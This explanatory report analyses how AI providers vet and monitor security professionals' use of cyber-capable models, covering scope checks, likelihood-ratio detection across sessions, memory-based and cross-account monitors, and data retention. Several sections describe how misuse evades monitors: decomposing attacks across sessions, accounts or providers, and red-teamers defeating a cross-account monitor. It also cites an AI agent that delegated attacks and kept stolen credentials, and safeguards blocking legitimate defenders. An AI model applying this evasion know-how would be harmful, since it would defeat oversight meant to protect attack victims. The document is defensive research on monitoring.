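OpenAI reported that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors. But the tests covered many subjects besides cybersecurity and left out the outer filters that block many requests in practice. Both companies still mainly direct security professionals to apply for trusted access.

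### Ways to check permission

A monitor can better tell malicious work from authorised work if the provider gives it evidence from outside the conversation, most simply a declared scope. Anthropic already uses a broad version, tying each approval to the organisation's own systems or, for managed services, the customer's. For a more precise scope, testers would register each job in advance, listing its target addresses, dates, permitted techniques and a contact at the client. The monitor could then flag work outside the registered scope.

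Declaring targets in advance would add little paperwork for penetration testers, who usually agree these details with their clients anyway. It would be harder for bug hunters, who may change targets several times a day, and for incident responders, who often don't know in advance which machines an attacker has used. A list of upcoming tests would also be valuable to thieves, and a dishonest user could declare a victim's address as an authorised target.

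Requiring proof of control makes it harder to lie about being authorised. Anthropic already requires something similar from customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. An Amazon customer, for example, creates a special role inside their cloud account to show that they control it. This ties the approval to the right account but doesn't restrict what the user may attack. A provider could apply the same idea to targets by asking the client to place a unique code on the system before the test and having the model refuse to attack any system without one.

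Placing the code would work well for a company testing its own servers, but it wouldn't prove ownership, because an intruder with administrator access could place it too. An honest bug hunter couldn't, so the company offering the reward would have to confirm its rules directly with the provider. Much vulnerability research also begins with a researcher studying a downloaded program on a private computer, where there is nothing to verify.

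Comparing each customer's activity with their own baseline needs less cooperation. Axelsson distinguished signature detection, which looks for known bad patterns, from anomaly detection, which looks for behaviour that is unusual for a particular user. Anomaly detection suits approved accounts better because it doesn't treat a tester's everyday exploits as suspicious. It may also catch an account thief whose interests differ from the owner's. But an honest tester's work can change suddenly when they take on a new client, and a malicious insider's attack may look like their normal work. Axelsson also warned that an attacker could gradually train such a system to accept malicious activity as normal.

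Human reviewers can weigh all this evidence and ask the customer to explain, but they have limited time. If each alert in the earlier example took an hour to investigate, a 1% false positive rate would mean about five weeks of work for one person, and a 30% rate would mean about three years.

Combining checks is the most promising way to reduce that workload. Suppose a baseline check and a scope check each catch 90% of misuse and wrongly flag 1% of innocent accounts. If their errors are independent and the provider investigates only accounts that fail both, the false positive rate drops to 0.01%. Recall falls to 81%, but about 80% of alerts are now correct. In practice, the errors would overlap because an unexpected new project could fail both checks, so the gain would be smaller. The provider would also need another way to find misuse that passes either check.

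### The comparison with banks

Banks have a similar problem, because a payment to a criminal can look just like a payment to a supplier. Helton compares the Cyber Verification Program with banks' "know your customer" checks, in which a bank identifies the customer, establishes what activity is normal for them, and examines higher-risk customers more closely. Identity checks and access tiers correspond fairly well to the first and third parts.

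Helton likens the second part to Anthropic's blocking of potentially malicious requests, but the match is weaker because a bank compares each customer's activity with what it expects from that customer. A large cash deposit may be normal for a supermarket but strange for a student. An AI provider would need to judge exploit requests the same way, using the customer's declared work and past activity.

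Legal responsibility also differs between banks and AI companies. US law requires banks to make these checks and doesn't let them escape liability by ignoring obvious signs of crime. In spring 2026, Helton thought it would take a lawsuit to show whether an AI company's checks protect it from liability when a customer uses its model in an attack.

Banks also have better information than AI providers. A bank can see how much money is moving and which account will receive it, and another bank has usually checked the recipient. An AI provider may see only a request for code, with no sign of where the user will run it. Even if the request names a target, the provider often has no independent record of who owns the system or whether the owner agreed. Proof that the user controls the system would supply part of that record.

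## Can misuse be detected when it is spread over many sessions or accounts?

In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user can combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful. It therefore assesses cyber risk at the level of a whole operation or campaign. Its catastrophic scenarios are a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. An attacker would probably need many conversations to do any of these, and each might look acceptable by itself. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to connect weak evidence from different sessions, accounts, products and tools.

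### How weak evidence adds up

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change the estimated odds of misuse. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if someone is misusing the account, divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody is. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of sessions on misused accounts and 10% of sessions on other accounts. A flag has a ratio of 0.3/0.1, so it triples the odds of misuse. A session without a flag has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, so it lowers the odds by about 22%.

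If the sessions are independent, the ratios multiply. After n sessions with k flags:

odds of misuse = starting odds × 3ᵏ × (0.7/0.9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If someone is misusing 1 account in 2,000, the starting odds are 1 to 1,999. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on connecting the sessions:

| Sessions the provider can connect | Flags | Combined ratio | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
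| 20 on one account | 6 | About 22 | About 1% |
| 60 on one account | 18 | About 10,000 | About 83% |
| 60 split evenly over three unlinked accounts | 6 on each | About 22 on each | About 1% on each |

The monitor flags 30% of the sessions in every row. An innocent account would typically have 6 flags in 60 sessions, which would lower the odds of misuse about a thousandfold, so the same calculation can also help a provider rule out misuse.

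The assumption of independence is often wrong, because sessions on the same project resemble each other. If sessions come in groups of three that always get the same result, 60 sessions provide only 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the probability of misuse falls from 83% to about 1%. A provider that ignored this could restrict an honest researcher who had spent several weeks on one exploit. Counting each project once would be safer, or measuring how strongly flags cluster on accounts the provider has already investigated.

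Misuse is even harder to detect on approved accounts, because honest testers regularly do work that looks like an attack. If the monitor flagged 25% of their sessions instead of 10%, the same 60 sessions would raise the probability of misuse only from 0.05% to about 0.07%. More evidence of the same kind would help only slowly, so the provider would gain more from a different kind, such as activity against a target outside the tester's agreed scope.

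### Reading a whole conversation

Requests are easiest to connect when they are in a single conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an inexpensive second model to read the conversation as it grows and judge the requests as a whole.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared two monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and a similar number of harmless ones. A monitor that saw only the current message caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks, while one that read the whole conversation caught 95.6%. Each was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. The second monitor also had a higher AUC, at 0.96 compared with 0.90. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random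 harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The monitors did much worse on timing. The researchers checked whether each monitor's first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before it completed the goal. The monitor that read everything flagged within this window in only 16.6% of harmful tasks, and the best design did so in 49.5%. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, during preparation. An early flag is better than a late one for stopping an attack, but a reviewer may find nothing then to confirm the suspicion.

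A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for normal use, because misuse is so rare that nearly every flag would be wrong. And one AI model wrote all the replies and simulated all the tools in the test, so real conversations may be harder to classify.

A method that takes less computation is to track the model's activations over time. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier that carries information forward as the model works. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that read the text. The researchers set both to flag no more than 5% of harmless work in a calibration set. With 64 simultaneous users and one additional processor, the classifier reduced the system's output by 0.6%. A provider could run a classifier like this on every session but would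 need another system to connect the results across sessions.

Sometimes a provider cannot link requests even when they come from the same user. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour checks certain API requests individually because they arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. It can send an alert about a single request, but it can't combine the requests into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

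### Keeping a memory across sessions

A provider could store everything a user does and have a model reread it before each answer, but this would be slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tested several ways to keep only the relevant parts.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used a classifier to score every request and stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones. A language model then read the stored requests together and decided whether the user seemed harmful. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC was 0.71 for single requests and 0.86 with the stored requests. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

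Storing the most suspicious requests worked better than storing the most recent ones, because ordinary activity pushes old evidence out of a short recent history. But false alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's activity. The simulated users had between 10 and 400 earlier requests, all based on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, so their histories were much more uniform than a real customer's.

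In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) recorded what users had obtained instead of what they seemed to want. Experts first listed the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a model compared the AI's output with these lists, and the system added any new components to that user's inventory. It flagged the user once the inventory contained a set share of the components of any one attack.

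The researchers compared this detector with two others on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other kept the 20 most suspicious messages, following a design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026).

| Detector | Share of flags that were right | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
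| Inventory of components | About 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from having a memory, since the two designs that had one performed almost equally well. The inventory lost less recall than the message store when the researchers filled a user's history with repeated messages. With 25 copies, recall fell from 73% to 66% for the inventory and from 59% to 43% for the message store.

The inventory would need changes before it could work on approved accounts. It only grows, so a penetration tester might complete every list after a few years of legitimate work. The provider could start a new inventory for each authorised test, or ignore components that the test requires. The experts also have to anticipate each kind of attack, and the study's attack data covered only phishing and a simple incendiary weapon.

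Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, proposed that when a new request arrives, a small model should search past requests for any that may serve the same purpose, even if the subjects differ. Questions about ticket security features, home printing and resale websites, for example, might all support a plan to sell fake concert tickets. A second model then judges the new request together with the retrieved ones. One judging model's recall rose from 52.1% with one retrieved request to 74.1% with five, while about 91% of its flags were right.

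The researchers also mixed their test requests with 50,000 real ones from ChatGPT users. The top search result for a test request came from the same task 95.7% of the time. Adding similar-looking requests with other purposes lowered this to 77.2%. For harmful tasks in the hardest version of the test, no search model found the right match more than 62.2% of the time. This is a serious weakness in detecting misuse on approved accounts, where many users do similar work for unrelated clients.

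### Comparing activity across accounts

The 2025 espionage campaign shows that connecting sessions can work in practice. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They built a monitor that does this automatically for all accounts at once:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
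2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then groups it with similar work from any account.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious examples, a second model reads the strongest examples together.
4. The second model decides whether to allow the new request.

Most requests never reach the second model, so about 99% had almost no extra delay. For the test, the researchers spread cybersecurity exercises over several simulated accounts and hid them among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions.

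| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But the improvement is modest, and both monitors did worse when harmful conversations were rarer. Misuse of approved accounts is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. An error rate of 1.47% across 27,200 harmless conversations means about 400 unnecessary interruptions.

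Harmful and harmless work were also easier to tell apart in the test than they are for a provider monitoring approved users. The test classed the exploit exercises as prohibited, and the harmless traffic was ordinary software and web tasks. But on a Daybreak Blue account, writing a proof of concept is an approved use. A fairer test would hide a few malicious accounts among those of hundreds of real penetration testers, but providers would have to supply sensitive customer records or build a very good simulation.

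Most of these studies also tested fixed attacks. Isak and Dressman assumed that attackers would not adapt or open a second account. In a harder test of the cross-account monitor, six people who knew its full design tried to defeat it for two months. They found that related work could end up in different groups, which delayed review, and that ambiguous examples could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the system to check several related groups and remove duplicates, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

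In the trial, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. It could do so because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts, so a provider could use an attempt on one account to protect the others.

### Evidence that links accounts

Similar activity on several accounts is only one sign that the same person controls them. Isak and Dressman suggest checking payment methods, device characteristics, authentication tokens and network addresses, which are harder to vary between accounts than usernames. Companies also use long-lasting identities, relationships between users, content and timing to detect fraud, according to *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026).

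Each kind of evidence can mislead:

| Evidence | What it may show | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | One person verified both accounts | A researcher keeps personal and work accounts |
| Payment method | One person pays for both | A company card pays for a whole team |
| Device | Both accounts use one computer | Colleagues share a laboratory machine |
| Network address | Both users are in one place | Thousands of people share a university network |
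| Similar work | Both users have the same goal | Two companies are testing for the same new flaw |

After the React2Shell announcement, many defenders had good reason to ask for almost the same code in the same week. A provider that treated similar requests as proof of coordination would suspect the defenders who responded fastest.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a method for detecting sudden changes in a user's writing style, which may mean that someone has sold the account or automated it. This could help a provider find resold access, but an approved researcher's style could also change if they start using a script or let an AI agent write the prompts.

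Wrong links can hide misuse as well as make innocent people look guilty. Suppose a provider wrongly attributes three accounts to one person, and only one of them is misused. In the earlier example, that account has a ratio of about 22. The other two each have 2 flags in 20 sessions, as expected for innocent users, and including them lowers the combined ratio to about 0.2. The provider would then think misuse less likely than it did before seeing any evidence. If it instead linked one of those innocent accounts to the three that an attacker controls, it would estimate a 33% chance that the innocent user was involved.

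The same problem affects approved organisations. A team with Red Team Access may have up to 75 users, and the honest work of 74 of them could outweigh evidence of misuse by the other. Providers should therefore assess each person as well as the team.

Linking also reduces privacy for users who aren't suspected of anything. The provider has to keep records for longer, compare them across accounts, and perhaps connect a name to work that the user wanted to keep separate. Liao and colleagues warn that a searchable history would require decisions about consent, retention, staff access and audits. A store of security researchers' requests would be valuable to a thief because it could reveal unfixed flaws. A provider could reduce these risks by storing scores and short summaries where possible, and by requiring a strong reason before staff can connect them to a name.

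### The price of another account

Ordinary accounts can be easy to replace, as Zhipu's rapid turnover of fraudulent accounts showed. Brown and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on covert misuse that changing accounts still takes effort, because each new one may need a different payment method or identity. Frequent switching may also create patterns that the provider can detect.

Vetting makes extra accounts considerably harder to get. If one person applies twice with the same identity document, the provider can link the accounts immediately, so a second unlinked account requires another person's identity or a convincing forgery. In the earlier example, each account stayed near 1% because it had only 20 sessions. Spreading 600 sessions that way would require 30 approved identities.

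Hardware keys raise the price of an existing account more than the cost of opening a new one, because they make existing accounts harder to sell or steal. One key can hold separate credentials for several accounts, and WebAuthn's privacy protections prevent the website from recognising that those accounts share a device.

These obstacles apply only to work that needs approved access. An attacker may be able to do other parts of the same operation on ordinary accounts, so it would make sense for a provider to also look for links between approved and ordinary accounts.

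### Work divided between companies

If someone does half of a task with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's, each company sees only its own half. In the earlier example, each would have 30 sessions with 9 flags and estimate the probability of misuse at about 5%, while an estimate from the combined evidence would be 83%.

Zhipu and the covert platform for life scientists divided their work between Claude and a competitor's model. Isak and Dressman left the study of attacks that combine different model families to future research, and Liao and colleagues list the use of separate providers as a gap in their defence.

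Companies share some information about threats. In its September report, Anthropic said it had shared intelligence on its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It also published attackers' aliases, the names of their malware and other details, hoping to help other developers recognise similar activity. Anthropic had itself received a tip from OpenAI about one of the influence campaigns. Its wording does not make clear how quickly companies share information or whether they would name a suspicious approved user before they had proof.

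Speed matters because, when the work is divided, neither company may ever have enough evidence to start an investigation. If the companies could confirm that two accounts belonged to the same person, each could share only its likelihood ratio, about 100 in this example, instead of the prompts. Multiplying the two ratios gives the same result as combining all 60 sessions if the evidence is independent.

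Confirming that the accounts belong to one person would be harder. The companies would have to compare personal details, which would work only for people who had given both companies the same identity. Vetted users are the most likely to have done so. A mistake would also harm them the most, because a false alarm at one company could cause an honest researcher to lose access to both companies' models.

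## What activity can a provider not see?

A penetration tester's conversation with a model may contain a client's network addresses, a working password and an exploit for an unpatched flaw. Many security teams don't want the provider to keep a copy that a thief could steal, so they ask for zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them.

This conflicts with monitoring over time. In the earlier example, the provider had to connect all 60 of a user's sessions to reach an 83% probability of misuse, and it can't connect sessions it has discarded. Deleting records after a fixed period causes a milder version of the problem. If the user spreads the 60 sessions evenly over 90 days and the provider deletes records after 30 days, it never has more than about 20 sessions to compare, from which it would estimate only a 1% probability of misuse.

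### Anthropic's retention rule

Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, since 9 June 2026. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

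Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* defends the rule by saying the company needs stored data to compare activity across sessions and accounts. Anthropic also finds it hard to detect when business customers' credentials have been stolen unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Everyone in the Cyber Verification Program must accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic lets those organisations use the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Their accounts have looser safeguards and no stored conversations, so Anthropic can probably see less of their activity than that of other approved accounts.

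Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often an account triggers them. But it can't reread the conversations to find out why, or search them when it learns of a new kind of attack. Even the 30-day rule would leave large gaps in the record of a campaign like CyberXero's, which lasted more than two months.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

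Anthropic's proposed solution is to let the customer hold the records. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The system works like this:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this activity. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.
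3. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

Anthropic's software can compare sessions, but Anthropic's employees can't read them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of what checks on single requests can miss. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

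Having the customer review the alerts has two advantages. Banks and law firms often have strict rules on who may see their data, and their own staff already have clearance. A bank's security team also knows which tests it has authorised, so it can recognise work outside the agreed scope more easily than a reviewer at Anthropic can.

The arrangement is much weaker if the attacker is the customer or one of its administrators. A sham firm that had passed vetting would receive the alert about its own attack, and a malicious administrator at a genuine firm might too. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether it would also learn of the alert, what it would do if a customer ignored one, or what would happen if a customer, who controls the storage and the keys, cut off the monitor's access.

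Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Only eligible organisations can use it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has publicly taken the opposite position on retention, promising in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention for the most advanced models. This option is available to approved customers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

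OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing, which uses automated systems to look for patterns across a customer's stored interactions. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity but doesn't see the conversation. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a restriction. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August and now lists it among its data controls.

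OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to restrict an account, so a sham firm would not be the only one to learn of its misuse. But the alert's category and severity are little help in determining whether a professional tester had permission. An honest firm could settle the question by sharing the conversation, but its contract with the client might forbid that, so OpenAI can't treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

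Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which organisations must request separately. OpenAI says in its instructions for Daybreak Red that API projects with zero retention generally also need Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, organisations with zero retention face additional blocks on individual requests. These blocks partly make up for the missing history, but they may interrupt honest work more often.

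| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Anthropic's zero retention | Only in records the customer keeps | The customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer |
| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
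| OpenAI's zero retention | Only in records the customer keeps | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI sees the alert's category and severity |

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers have flagged and have staff read it. It must tell the customer in writing first. The notice is fair to innocent customers, but it gives a customer who is misusing the models time to stop before OpenAI starts keeping records.

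Zero retention doesn't cover every feature either. If a security team uploads a client's source code through OpenAI's file-storage feature, the file stays there until someone deletes it or it expires.

### Cloud platforms and stateless requests

Customers who reach a model through a cloud company may be harder to monitor. Because Amazon Bedrock lacks human review of safety flags, Anthropic's programme admits only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption. Anthropic doesn't keep these customers' conversations, so it has little to review even when a classifier flags their work.

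Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should open the programme to more Bedrock customers. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms in the beta, but in early December Anthropic was still instructing Bedrock customers to wait for the system. On Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company will run the safeguards, and all the data will stay in its environment. Monitoring will therefore depend partly on how well Amazon and Google operate a system that Anthropic designed.

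On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location before using the programme. How much of the customer's work Anthropic can see therefore depends on the customer's settings, though Anthropic can refuse access until those settings are correct.

OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which checks for models that exceed their instructions, can't join stateless API requests into one history because they lack a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI also doesn't apply this monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, an older API that doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI has not described the same limits for its separate misuse monitor.

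### Customers of the customer

A security firm may use one approved account to serve hundreds of clients. The provider has vetted the firm but may know nothing about the clients. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists companies that use its cyber models this way. Sophos, for example, uses them to verify routes an attacker could take into a client's systems, and SentinelOne's experts use them to analyse malware.

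Anthropic sorts such arrangements by who can direct the model. It accepts managed services, which the firm's own staff operate, and what it calls constrained products, whose users can't direct the model. Constrained products are limited to Defense Access and must have data retention turned on. Anthropic doesn't yet accept unconstrained products, such as a chatbot that passes the client's questions to the model. Through such a product, a client could ask for an exploit and the provider would see only the firm's name.

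Even with a managed service, the firm's staff have to catch any client who falsely claims to own a system, because the request that reaches Anthropic will look like the firm's ordinary work.

#### The safety identifier

OpenAI's safety identifier partly addresses this problem for products with many users by labeling each request to show which end user sent it. OpenAI recommends making the label by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which produces a string that doesn't directly reveal who the person is. If someone uses the product without logging in, OpenAI accepts a label for the session instead.

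OpenAI doesn't require companies to use these labels, but companies that don't use them risk having their whole organisation suspended. OpenAI suspends a single labelled user only after human review and warnings.

The label lets OpenAI tell users apart but doesn't prove who they are. A session label changes when a visitor comes back, and a dishonest company could invent any number of users. The same person may also have different labels in two products, unless both companies hash the same email address in the same way.

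Labels can also get lost between companies. Many developers send requests through a gateway, a service that connects one app to models from several providers. Vercel's gateway lets developers pass the safety identifier to OpenAI. If a gateway or the developer leaves it out, OpenAI sees one large stream of requests.

### After the output leaves the model

A provider may see an entire exploit and still not know what the user does with it. Suppose an approved tester asks a coding agent to write a React2Shell exploit and run it on a local test server. The commands and results usually return to the model, so the monitor can check them. If the tester then copies the file to another computer and runs it against a hospital, nothing returns to the model and the monitor has nothing to check.

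The user can also change the code, sell it or keep it for months. The developer of Brute Ratel traced a leaked licence because his program put the customer's name in its files. An AI provider could label exploits in the same way, but a user with the source code could delete the label.

Customers have more control than the provider over what happens on their own systems. OpenAI advises them to run security agents in isolated environments without access to production systems or the open internet. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, the customer should check the action against the approved scope, pause for human approval if the case is unclear, and stop the action if no one is available to review it. Audit logs give investigators a record that OpenAI doesn't have.

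These measures work well against careless staff and misbehaving agents, but not against an organisation that intends to attack, because it chooses its own settings.

### Models outside any provider's control

An attacker can avoid all this monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers. No provider can read the prompts or ban the user, and a skilled user can retrain the model to refuse less. The main drawback for the attacker is having to use a weaker model.

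*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far these models lag. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in October or November 2026. For Astra, released in September, the date would be March or April 2027. A typical lag is only a rough guide to any one model, but it suggests that the advantage over open-weight models lasts months rather than years.

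In a broader forecast on 2 June, Anthropic said many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, a period that began this month and ends in June 2027. Some may keep their models behind an API, where they could monitor users, but Anthropic warned that these companies could also release their models without safeguards against misuse.

#### Buying time for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a temporary lead is worth having. OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" in which defenders can prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. How much the lead helps depends on how fast people fix the flaws they find. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open after a lead of L months is:

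share still open = 2^(−L/h)

With a lead of 6.5 months, defenders would leave 22% of the flaws unfixed if they fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, and 69% if they fixed half every year. These repair speeds are invented, and the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that defenders find all the flaws on the first day.

There is good evidence that defenders have used their lead to find flaws. The first members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. There is less evidence that defenders have fixed what they found. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed it. But Anthropic identified checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck, so the number of flaws found doesn't show how many systems are safer.

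Criminals and spies have stolen API keys and posed as testers to use closed models, which suggests that they didn't consider open-weight models a full substitute. But stolen keys also provide free computing and concealment, so model quality may not have been the main attraction.

#### A burden on defenders

Critics reply that the controls mostly slow down people who follow the rules. The clearest evidence for this view is the Hugging Face incident, in which commercial safeguards blocked the company's investigation and it used a Chinese open-weight model to finish. Attackers can also switch models. When Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's cyber work, Zhipu employees moved to another American company's model.

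The wait for vetted access also shortens the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up. Defenders outside Project Glasswing could not apply for Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program until October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models were close to matching Mythos Preview by then. Those defenders got newer and stronger versions, so they still benefited, but much less than the Glasswing members who had started in April.

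Both arguments can be right about different tasks. If an open-weight model can already write a particular exploit, blocking that request on a closed model slows defenders and hardly affects attackers. For a task that only the newest models can do, such as breaking into a hardened browser, the block may delay an attack by several months. Providers could therefore regularly test the best open-weight models and lift restrictions on whatever those models can already do.
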